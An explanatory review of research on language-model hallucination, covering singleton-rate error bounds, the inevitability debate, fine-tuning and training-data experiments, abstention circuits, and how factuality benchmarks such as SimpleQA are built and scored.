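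To estimate that chance without knowing what is missing, the researchers use a method devised by Alan Turing and published by I. J. Good in 1953, now called Good–Turing estimation. Take ten sentences that state birthdays: six about Einstein, two about Marie Curie, and one each about two private people. Remove any one sentence and check whether the other nine still mention the same person. They don't in two cases out of ten, so the estimated chance that the next sentence concerns someone new is 20%. This share of examples whose fact appears exactly once is the singleton rate, $\mathrm{sr}$. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

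$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $\min_c|E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The term with $N$ allows for an unrepresentative sample. Kalai and colleagues derive it in the paper's supplement, where they also describe an algorithm that nearly reaches the limit. The algorithm memorizes every answer in the training data. On all other questions it says "I don't know" as often as the training text does, and otherwise picks an answer at random. For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and a $\delta$ of 0, the formulas give:

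| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate | Highest error rate of the memorizing algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no limit above 0 | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

In the paper's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a fair summary only when $N$ is very large. If the limit applies to birthday questions alone, $N$ counts only the birthday examples.

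The illustration also obscures that the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. In the ten sentences above, half of the people appear only once, but the singleton rate is 20%. The limit also applies to questions asked in the same proportions as in the training text, where six in ten concern Einstein. Someone who asks only about private people should expect a much higher error rate.

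Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove these errors. People write it when they lack an answer, so a model that imitates them learns how often they write it, not which facts are missing from its own training data. The memorizing algorithm outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as it appears in the training text, and still makes errors at close to the singleton rate.

Country capitals appear many times in any large text collection. Their singleton rate is close to 0, so the theorem gives no useful minimum error rate, and models rarely get them wrong. A private person's date of death, however, may appear in only one obituary. More training data repeats some facts but also adds new people. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection becomes. According to Kalai and colleagues, later experiments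 largely confirm the link between hallucinations, the singleton rate and calibration.

References to books and articles don't fit this pattern. Authors and publishers list the same work on web pages, on CVs and in indexes, so most references should appear more than once. Yet models have been notorious for inventing them. Some errors therefore have another cause, which is consistent with Theorem 3 because it gives only a minimum.

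### Models that represent a problem badly

Some models can't separate valid answers from errors however much data they see. Let $G$ be all the classifiers that a type of model can produce, with any parameters and any threshold, and let $\mathrm{opt}(G)$ be the lowest misclassification rate among them. In Theorem 2, $\mathrm{opt}(G)$ can take the place of $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$. The result is useless for a true-or-false question, however, because such a question has only one wrong answer and the term $|V|/|E|$ is then at least 100%. Theorem 4 covers questions with exactly one valid response, where abstaining is not allowed:

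$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\left(1-\frac1C\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

Here $C$ is the smallest number of choices for any question.

The paper's example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it and was common in the 1980s and 1990s. Suppose the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are equally likely, and the only valid endings are "her mind" and "his mind", respectively. A trigram model uses only the words "out of" to predict the next word, so it gives the same probabilities after both prompts. If it writes "her" 70% of the time and "his" 30% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time about the woman and 70% of the time about the man, an average of 50%. Any other split between "her" and "his" gives the same average. The theorem also gives 50%, since $C$ is 2 and $\mathrm{opt}(G)$ is one half. Training on more text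 would not lower this error rate, but using more of the preceding words would.

Theorem 4 has no $\delta$, so its limit still applies after post-training if the model must choose one of the answers.

Letter counting is a more recent example. OpenAI's preprint reports that DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did similarly badly, with answers as high as 7. These models receive the word in pieces such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so most of its letters are not separate inputs. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as the preprint assumes, missing facts are an unlikely explanation for V3's errors. The preprint also mentions that such questions may differ from the models' training text. Results for one word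 are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and no theorem gives a minimum error rate for letter counting.

Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because their parameters, which must store much else, have too little room for titles. Guo and Li (2026) develop this idea into a theory in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. They make the task easier than in real life by assuming that the training data is perfect, the model may abstain, and every statement absent from the data counts as false. The model only has to recognize the statements it has seen.

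Guo and Li calculate how much memory a system needs to distinguish facts from false statements when false statements vastly outnumber true ones. A system that recognizes every fact and wrongly accepts a share $\varepsilon$ of the false statements needs about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per fact. That is about 6.6 bits per fact to accept 1% of false statements, and about 10 bits to accept 0.1%. At 1%, a system tested on birthdays would accept between three and four wrong dates per person on average.

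Guo and Li prove that if memory is limited and training penalizes errors with the usual logarithmic loss, the best strategy is to assign the same high confidence to every fact and to some false statements. Forgetting some facts or becoming less sure of everything are worse uses of the memory. Unlike Theorem 3, this result predicts errors even about facts that appear many times in the training data. Applying it to a real model requires knowing how much memory the model uses for facts of a given kind. Guo and Li argue that this can be much less than the number of parameters suggests, because grammar and reasoning also take up memory.

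### Models that escape the limit

A model that always answers "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so no valid theorem can give it a minimum error rate above zero. Horokh and Rizzo work through this case. If 10% of the training text is "I don't know", the rule accepts only that response and rejects every other valid text. The misclassification rate is therefore 45%, which the theorem doubles to 90%. All of the model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 10% of real text, so $\delta$ is also 90%. Subtracting $\delta$ leaves a minimum error rate of zero.

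A model with a large $\delta$ can still be wrong often. If the earlier model that had learned half of the birthdays named one date with complete confidence for each of the remaining people, it would be wrong about 49.9% of the time, almost as often as before. But $\delta$ would rise to about 50%, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any errors. Setting an assistant's temperature to zero has much the same effect, because it turns an even spread of probabilities into a single fixed answer. The theorems therefore cover pretrained models whose probabilities match their training text, and they give no minimum error rate for a finished assistant that departs from that text.

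OpenAI's preprint argues that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models", meaning models fresh from pretraining. It describes a system that answers questions using only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise responds "I don't know". This system never hallucinates, but it lacks most of a language model's abilities. In a December 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, one of the researchers behind the theorems, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero. Whether it does depends partly on whether developers' tests reward guessing.

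Abstaining can avoid a hallucination but leave the task undone. Liu and colleagues imagine an AI agent that uses a web page but whose internal picture of the page lacks the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it can report that it is unsure how to proceed.

The limit in Kalai and Vempala's earlier paper rests on the same idea as Theorem 3, but without prompts or abstentions. With a probability of at least 99%,

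$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\text{singleton rate}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and miscalibration is a stricter measure than $\delta$. The formula suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where, when and why. For birthdays, with 364 falsehoods per fact, the third term alone subtracts 82 percentage points. Theorem 3 subtracts about half a point for the same reason, so it is much more informative about birthdays. Despite their title, Kalai and Vempala warn that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable".

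Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model in this earlier framework could avoid errors by giving up calibration. They found that this is not enough. The model must also produce nothing outside its training data. The innovation rate, $g(U)$, is their name for the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. They prove that the expected hallucination rate is at least

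$$g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $|U|$ is the number of statements absent from the training data. If true statements are rare, almost everything new that the model writes is false.

The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. That is reasonable for private people's birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule from examples and apply it to new sums. Das and Srivastava also tested the relation on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and the innovation rate closely tracked the hallucination rate. However, they counted a text as a hallucination if a person or a language model judged that it was not a review, so the test provides little evidence about false statements of fact. Das and Srivastava say that it is unclear whether the relation holds for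 modern language models, and that feedback on a model's output might reduce hallucinations without stopping innovation.

### The dispute over inevitability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes the much broader claim that every language model a computer can run will hallucinate, whatever its design or training. It assumes a function $f$ that gives the only correct output for each input, and it counts any other output as a hallucination.

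The proof uses diagonalization, a technique that Georg Cantor introduced to compare infinite sets. We list the models as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and all possible inputs as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$. We then define the correct answer to each $s_i$ as something other than what $h_i$ outputs, so every model is wrong about at least one input. To make each model wrong infinitely often, we instead define the correct answer to $s_i$ so that it differs from the outputs of all models from $h_0$ to $h_i$. Model $h_5$, for example, is then wrong about $s_5$ and every later input.

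The proof is valid, but it guarantees errors by defining the correct answers to contradict the models' outputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and acknowledges that the argument assumes a ground truth defined outside the list of models. Nothing in the proof indicates that the correct answers to questions about birthdays, medicine or law are defined to contradict the models.

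Much of the disagreement with Kalai and colleagues comes from how hallucination is defined. Xu and colleagues assign each input a single correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever some other answer is correct. The system with a database and a calculator therefore hallucinates on nearly every question by their definition, but on none by the definition in the *Nature* paper.

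Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the diagonal argument but deny that it matters in practice. A model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still make errors very rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many questions, but users see an error only about once in a million times they ask.

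Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, provided that all the training answers are acceptable and the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. Their proof uses a program that memorizes every question and answer in its training data and returns empty text for anything else.

The data required grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With only 26 letters and a space, there are about $4\times10^{28}$ different texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case without assuming something about language or the world. They do not claim that real models need this much data, since real questions follow patterns that a model can learn. They attribute hallucinations that cause trouble in practice to the data or the algorithm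 rather than to the diagonal argument.

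## Experiments on training data and on the inside of models

Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on a pretrained model's error rate, but it doesn't show what raises or lowers the rate in practice. To find out, researchers train models that differ only in their data, or alter one part of a trained model, and compare the errors.

### Changing how often facts appear

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The journal PNAS published their study in February 2026. They started with bigram models, which predict each item in a sequence from only the item before it. Every training statement listed six items from the film database IMDb: an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. Each model trained on 10,000 statements and generated 10,000 of its own.

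As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose roughly linearly, from about 0% to about 50%. A bigram model produces falsehoods by splicing statements together. For example, if the data contains two films by the same director, the model can begin with the title of one and end with the genre and year of the other. Models that used more context hallucinated less, but their hallucination rate still rose with the singleton rate.

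The result fits Kalai and Vempala's earlier theorem that the hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration, apart from two terms that are usually small. When every fact appeared once, the models hallucinated only about half the time, so their miscalibration must have been at least about 50 percentage points. Miao and Kearns did find that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They don't treat the lower bound as an exact formula, because the strength of the relationship varied with the model and the data.

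Next they changed the calibration but kept the original sample, and therefore its singleton rate, fixed. They counted 312 training statements, about 6% of the data, one extra time. This made calibration worse but halved the hallucination rate in some cases, with the largest effect where the singleton rate was high. The extra counts make the model overconfident about some true statements. Since its probabilities must still add up to 1, raising these lowers others, including those of false combinations.

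Because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, it allows this improvement but doesn't guarantee it. Repeating false statements would also worsen calibration, but it would increase hallucinations. When Miao and Kearns repeated every statement in the data, miscalibration and hallucination returned to their starting levels, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

They then fine-tuned four older transformers, the type of network behind today's assistants, on invented biographies. Lower singleton rates again meant fewer hallucinations. In one test they repeated 5% of the examples ten times during the last third of training, and T5-Small's hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy at completing sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. Without the repetition, however, that accuracy kept improving, so the lower hallucination rate had a cost.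 The timing also mattered:

| Models | Repetition early in training | Repetition late in training |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, T5-Large | Little or no change in hallucinations | Fewer hallucinations |
| GPT2-Medium, GPT2-Large | 8–10% fewer hallucinations | More hallucinations |

Most current assistants are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5, so the 40% figure may not carry over to them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model could start inserting the repeated facts where they don't belong. The paper lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", apparently Kalai and Vempala, so a replication by researchers unconnected with the theory would be valuable.

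Removing rare facts from the training data may also make models worse at scientific discovery. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained two families of open-weight models on data with controlled singleton rates. The models had to propose chemical formulas with requested properties, or changes to DNA that would produce a target activity. The correct answers dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Higher singleton rates consistently led to more correct discoveries.

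Kalai and Vempala's theorem assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves almost no room for discovery. Uzunoglu and colleagues add a set of promising candidates that the training data makes plausible without settling. If $\gamma$ is the average chance that a candidate the model writes is true, then

$$\frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected hallucinations}}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

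among those candidates. With $\gamma$ at one quarter, the model produces three falsehoods for each discovery. A model that never wrote an unseen statement would avoid these falsehoods but would discover nothing.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Example answers used in post-training can contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. Several researchers had suspected that such examples teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

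To determine which facts the model already knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large datasets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

The copies learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. With longer training, the copies memorized them and became less accurate on the test questions. A simple formula describes the pattern well:

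$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3K-8.3U$$

Here $K$ and $U$ are the shares of the fine-tuning data made up of known and unknown facts that the copy has learned. A similar formula held for kinds of questions absent from that data, so learning where obscure places are can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

The damage extended to facts that the original model had always answered correctly at temperature zero. A copy trained only on unknown facts got 95.6% of these right when training stopped early, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. A copy trained only on well-known facts got 98.7% and 98.4% right, respectively.

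Replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" prevented much of the harm. For a dataset with half known and half unknown facts, and training stopped early, the reported figures work out as follows:

| Training answer for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |

The percentages are shares of all test questions. The change removed more than half of the wrong answers but also about a sixth of the correct ones.

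In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such results. When a model can't connect a training question to anything it learned before, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions usually look like. It then gives similar answers to new unfamiliar questions.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, chosen so that the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's choices approached an even split between B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D. In another test, they labeled unfamiliar trivia questions "I don't know", and the model learned to give that reply mainly to unfamiliar questions. When they assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the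 model gave that reply equally often to familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Rewards had a similar effect in reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options then earns an average of

$$\tfrac14(2)+\tfrac34(-3)=-1.75$$

When the penalty for abstaining was 3 points, the same as for a wrong answer, guessing was the better choice, and the model guessed more often as questions became less familiar. With no penalty for abstaining, it abstained more often instead. In that case, answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%.

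Both studies provide causal evidence because they changed the training and observed the effect, but their question-answering tests each used a single model and short answers. Kang and colleagues also trained models to write biographies and describe the plots of books and films, with a second model scoring the texts for factual accuracy. Training the scoring model not to overrate unfamiliar material produced more factual texts than standard methods. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), later work by Sun and colleagues found that a newly learned answer also becomes more probable in unrelated contexts, which could explain how learning one fact damages a model's knowledge of others.

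*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) compares scientifically fine-tuned models with the general-purpose models they came from, using 18 models and 2,500 prompts. The fine-tuned models were less reliable in all five scientific fields. Because the study used existing models, they may differ in more than the novelty of their training facts. The automatic fact-checking tools also agreed only modestly with experts.

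### Rare facts and rare answers

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many pretraining documents were relevant to each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 relevant documents to over 55% on those with about 10,000. The counts are rough, because only a third of the documents in a sample of 300 contained enough information to answer the question.

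People who had the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many relevant documents. Removing the documents also shortened training by 30%, which may explain a small part of the drop, but the experiment is still much stronger evidence than the document counts alone that having more relevant documents in the training data improves accuracy.

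In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. They wrote four-option questions about people, places and other entities that appear either often or exactly once in that data.

| OLMo 2 model | Accuracy, frequent entities | Accuracy, entities seen once |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 86.5% | 53.6% |
| 13 billion | 87.7% | 60.9% |
| 32 billion | 92.2% | 68.2% |

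Larger models did better on rare entities but did not close the gap. Ye and colleagues did not change the training data, so this result is a correlation. It also concerns errors about things the models saw once, whereas Theorem 3 predicts errors about facts a model never saw.

Ye and colleagues argue that the models store many rare facts but fail to express them. A simple classifier that read the 7B model's internal activity scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect answers about rare entities, while the model itself answered only 53.6% correctly. The researchers acknowledge that the two numbers measure different things. Internal signs that an answer is wrong do not prove that the model stores the right answer.

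Hallucination is related to a prompt's wording as well as to the facts it asks about. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that models hallucinate less on average when prompts are made of word sequences common in the training data, though this is again a correlation.

Language models can make errors because the correct answer is an unlikely piece of text, even when the task requires no factual knowledge. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the fact that models are trained to predict the next token. A cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places is a good test, because the decoding rule is the same whatever the message. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely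 sequence of words.

OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, did better but showed the same pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy was 47% for the least likely answers and 92% for the most likely. The researchers controlled the answers but not the training, so these tests show that improbable answers cause errors but don't prove that next-token prediction is the reason. Both models are also old now.

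### Circuits for answering and abstaining

The studies so far look only at the data that goes into a model and the answers that come out. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when a question mentions a person. The researchers looked for patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, called features, and traced how these features affect each other. A group of connected features is called a circuit.

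Researchers found a circuit that is active by default and makes the model reply that it lacks the information to answer. A familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features that switch this circuit off. The unfamiliar name "Michael Batkin" doesn't, so the model declines to answer. When they artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model stated quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

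The same failure can occur without intervention when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. The features for a known name may then switch off the default reply, which is to decline, and the model invents an answer. Pretraining does little to reward declining by default, so post-training probably contributes much to this circuit.

The chess experiment is causal evidence for the circuit in one model. But Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what the method shows may be an artifact of the tools.

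Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a similar mechanism in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions came from three benchmarks, and some of them had no answer or lacked the information needed to find it. From each model's scores for the possible first tokens of its reply, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta(x)=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}$$

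where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any token that starts an answer to question $x$, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any token that starts a reply such as "I don't know". The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model went on to do 97.6% of the time.

To find which parts of the network determine $\Delta$, they attached an adjustable gate to each part and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then pressured all the gates to open and, separately, to close. Parts whose gates stayed open under pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed under pressure to open promote abstaining. Together, these parts made up a median of 5.2% of each network. The parts that promote answering tended to act earlier, and the later push towards abstaining was often too weak to reverse their effect.

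Making either group up to three times stronger changed the models' behavior in the expected direction:

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger push to answer | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger push to abstain | 19.7% | 41.5% |

These interventions reduce one type of error but increase the other. A small classifier trained on the circuit's activity did better than the models' own decisions, so the circuit contains information that the models don't fully use.

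Removing parts gave less consistent results. Without the parts that promote abstaining, the models answered more often, as expected. But removing the parts that promote answering also made them answer more often. In that case, 31.7% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts also help the model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

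The study does not cover wrong answers to questions that have a known answer, such as what PGGB stands for.

### Wrong answers from models that know the facts

In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make errors even when they have the necessary facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. A description might fit both Einstein and Fermi but add that the person did not formulate special relativity. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had to choose between the two names without searching the web. The researchers also asked the models about the decisive fact in two separate questions, one about each scientist.

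Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. With little reasoning, Claude chose the wrong scientist 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. More reasoning cut Claude's error rate to 6.2%. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, six of the eight model configurations made no errors, and the highest error rate was 3.4%.

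The intervention of adding the profiles shows that the models could usually compare the scientists when given the facts. The separate questions suggest that missing knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. Hu and colleagues propose that associations common in the training text outweigh the decisive fact. Their mathematical argument assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two competing associations, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

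The researchers didn't have the models' training data, so they could not measure how common any association was. They tested whether models favor famous names, measuring each scientist's fame by the length, page views and external links of their Wikipedia article. Instead, every model configuration made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. If frequency is the cause, it must be the frequency of particular associations, such as between a scientist and a prize or university.

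### From causes to error rates

None of these experiments used a representative sample of the questions people ask an assistant. Miao and Kearns could produce almost any hallucination rate up to 50% by choosing how often to repeat film facts. Hu and colleagues selected pairs of scientists who were easy to confuse with each other.

The figures from Nguyen and colleagues show how much the mix of questions matters. The unmodified models answered 29.6% of unanswerable questions. If half of all questions were unanswerable, the models would give unsupported answers to 14.8% of all questions, but if only 5% were, that share would be 1.5%. In the second case, strengthening the push to abstain would prevent about one unsupported answer in every 200 questions, but the models would also decline about 18 more questions that they could have answered.

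## Tests with short factual questions, and how they are scored

To measure an error rate, researchers ask many models the same questions, often several thousand, and mark every answer against an answer key. They often choose short factual questions because names and dates are easy to mark. The resulting rates are precise, but they apply to questions that researchers deliberately made hard. The rates also depend on the scoring formula, and two common formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

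### One question, one agreed answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA in 2024, and it soon became a standard test of this kind. One of its 4,326 questions asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how human annotators wrote the questions. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time and a web page to support it. An annotator could not ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" would both be right, so the question had to ask for the city or the company. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched.

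In SimpleQA, a language model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Suppose the question is which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. A reply that names both men is also incorrect, even if it expresses uncertainty about van Dijk. "I don't know" counts as not attempted, and so does advice to look the answer up online. SimpleQA counts hedged errors as incorrect, although Yona and colleagues would not call them hallucinations.

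The annotators also filtered the questions for difficulty. They saw four replies to each question from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one reply was wrong. Wei and colleagues then tested Anthropic's models to check that the remaining questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. A model's error share on SimpleQA therefore describes its performance on fairly obscure facts that a model from 2023 or 2024 had already got wrong. Like an error rate on HalluScore, it doesn't apply to ordinary questions.

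Google researchers found other peculiarities in the questions. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, counted 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because individual annotators had settled on an easy formula. They cut the set to 1,000 questions in several steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source document | 3,095 |
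| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions on which sources conflict | 1,073 |
| Keep the hardest | 1,000 |

An earlier step also selected for difficulty. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among similar questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. This may have put these models and related ones at a disadvantage. On a combined score explained below, GPT-4o did 3.5 points worse on the new set than on the old one, Claude Opus 4 did 4.0 points worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 did 4.4 points worse. OpenAI's o4-mini, which was not used in the selection, did 2.9 points better.

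Haas and colleagues also changed how answers are graded. For many numerical questions, the answer key now gives a range. For example, the exact number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, but any answer from 8,199 to 8,365 is marked correct. A reply that lists several possible answers without choosing one now counts as not attempted, whereas the original grading instructions treated it as wrong.

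The models in these tests normally work without a search engine. When Haas and colleagues allowed tools such as search, performance on SimpleQA Verified was nearly perfect, so the error rates below don't apply to an assistant that looks things up.

Later tests kept much of this design. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) uses the same three marks for questions in Chinese. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a Google test drawn from questions that reflect the interests of many users, which brings it closer to real use. However, the test includes only those questions that were challenging for models, so its error rates do not estimate how often ordinary users would get wrong answers either.

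### Machine-written questions for professional fields

The testing company Artificial Analysis wanted questions closer to paid work than to trivia. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and other fields. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then filtered and revised them. One draft asked what error "the example of super.prop" produces, which makes sense only to someone looking at the source. The revised version asks which JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop. GPT-5 discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified because it tested knowledge of the document rather than the subject.

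Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard. They acknowledge that having GPT-5 write the questions could favor related models, and that the questions are all in English and focus more on English-speaking countries.

The test differs from SimpleQA in two ways that affect the results. Its prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, while SimpleQA gives no such advice. It also has a fourth mark, "partially correct", for answers at the wrong level of detail. If the correct answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partially correct.

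In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that no longer separate the best models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that most models score lower on it as a result. A drop in a model's score between versions therefore does not mean that the model got worse.

### Nine figures from the same answers

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, on all of SimpleQA. Let $c$, $i$ and $n$ be the percentages of questions that a model answered correctly, answered incorrectly and did not attempt. The first three rows below are their results, and the others follow from them:

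| Measure | Formula | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $c$ | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Error share | $i$ | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstentions | $n$ | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct given attempted | $c/(c+i)$ | 43.5% | 21.1% |
| Wrong given attempted | $i/(c+i)$ | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate | $i/(i+n)$ | 24.8% | 96.7% |
| F-score | $2c/(2c+2i+n)$ | 23.4% | 20.9% |
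| Net score | $c-i$ | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct or abstained | $c+n$ | 79.2% | 23.2% |

GPT-5-mini does better than o4-mini on every measure that accounts for wrong answers, though o4-mini has higher accuracy. Out of 1,000 questions, o4-mini would give 46 more correct answers than GPT-5-mini and 560 more wrong ones.

GPT-5-mini's "hallucination rate" could be given as 20.8%, 56.5% or 24.8%, depending on the denominator, so the denominator has to be stated. The error share of 20.8% is the chance that a question from this test produces a false answer. The 56.5% leaves out abstentions, so it is the relevant figure for someone who already has an answer from GPT-5-mini. Artificial Analysis' rate of 24.8% covers only the questions that the model fails to answer correctly. GPT-5-mini gives a wrong answer to about a quarter of these and abstains on the rest.

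Sampling error is too small to explain these differences. For a share $s$ measured on $N$ questions, the usual 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{N}}$$

For o4-mini's accuracy, the margin of error is 1.2 percentage points. It accounts only for chance variation in which questions the annotators wrote by this method, not for how those questions differ from a typical user's.

Haas and colleagues used an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and "correct given attempted", so a model needs to do reasonably well on both. But models with similar F-scores can make very different numbers of errors. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 had an F-score of 28.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 28.2%. Opus attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 16.3% of all questions wrong, while Gemini attempted nearly all of them and got 69.1% wrong.

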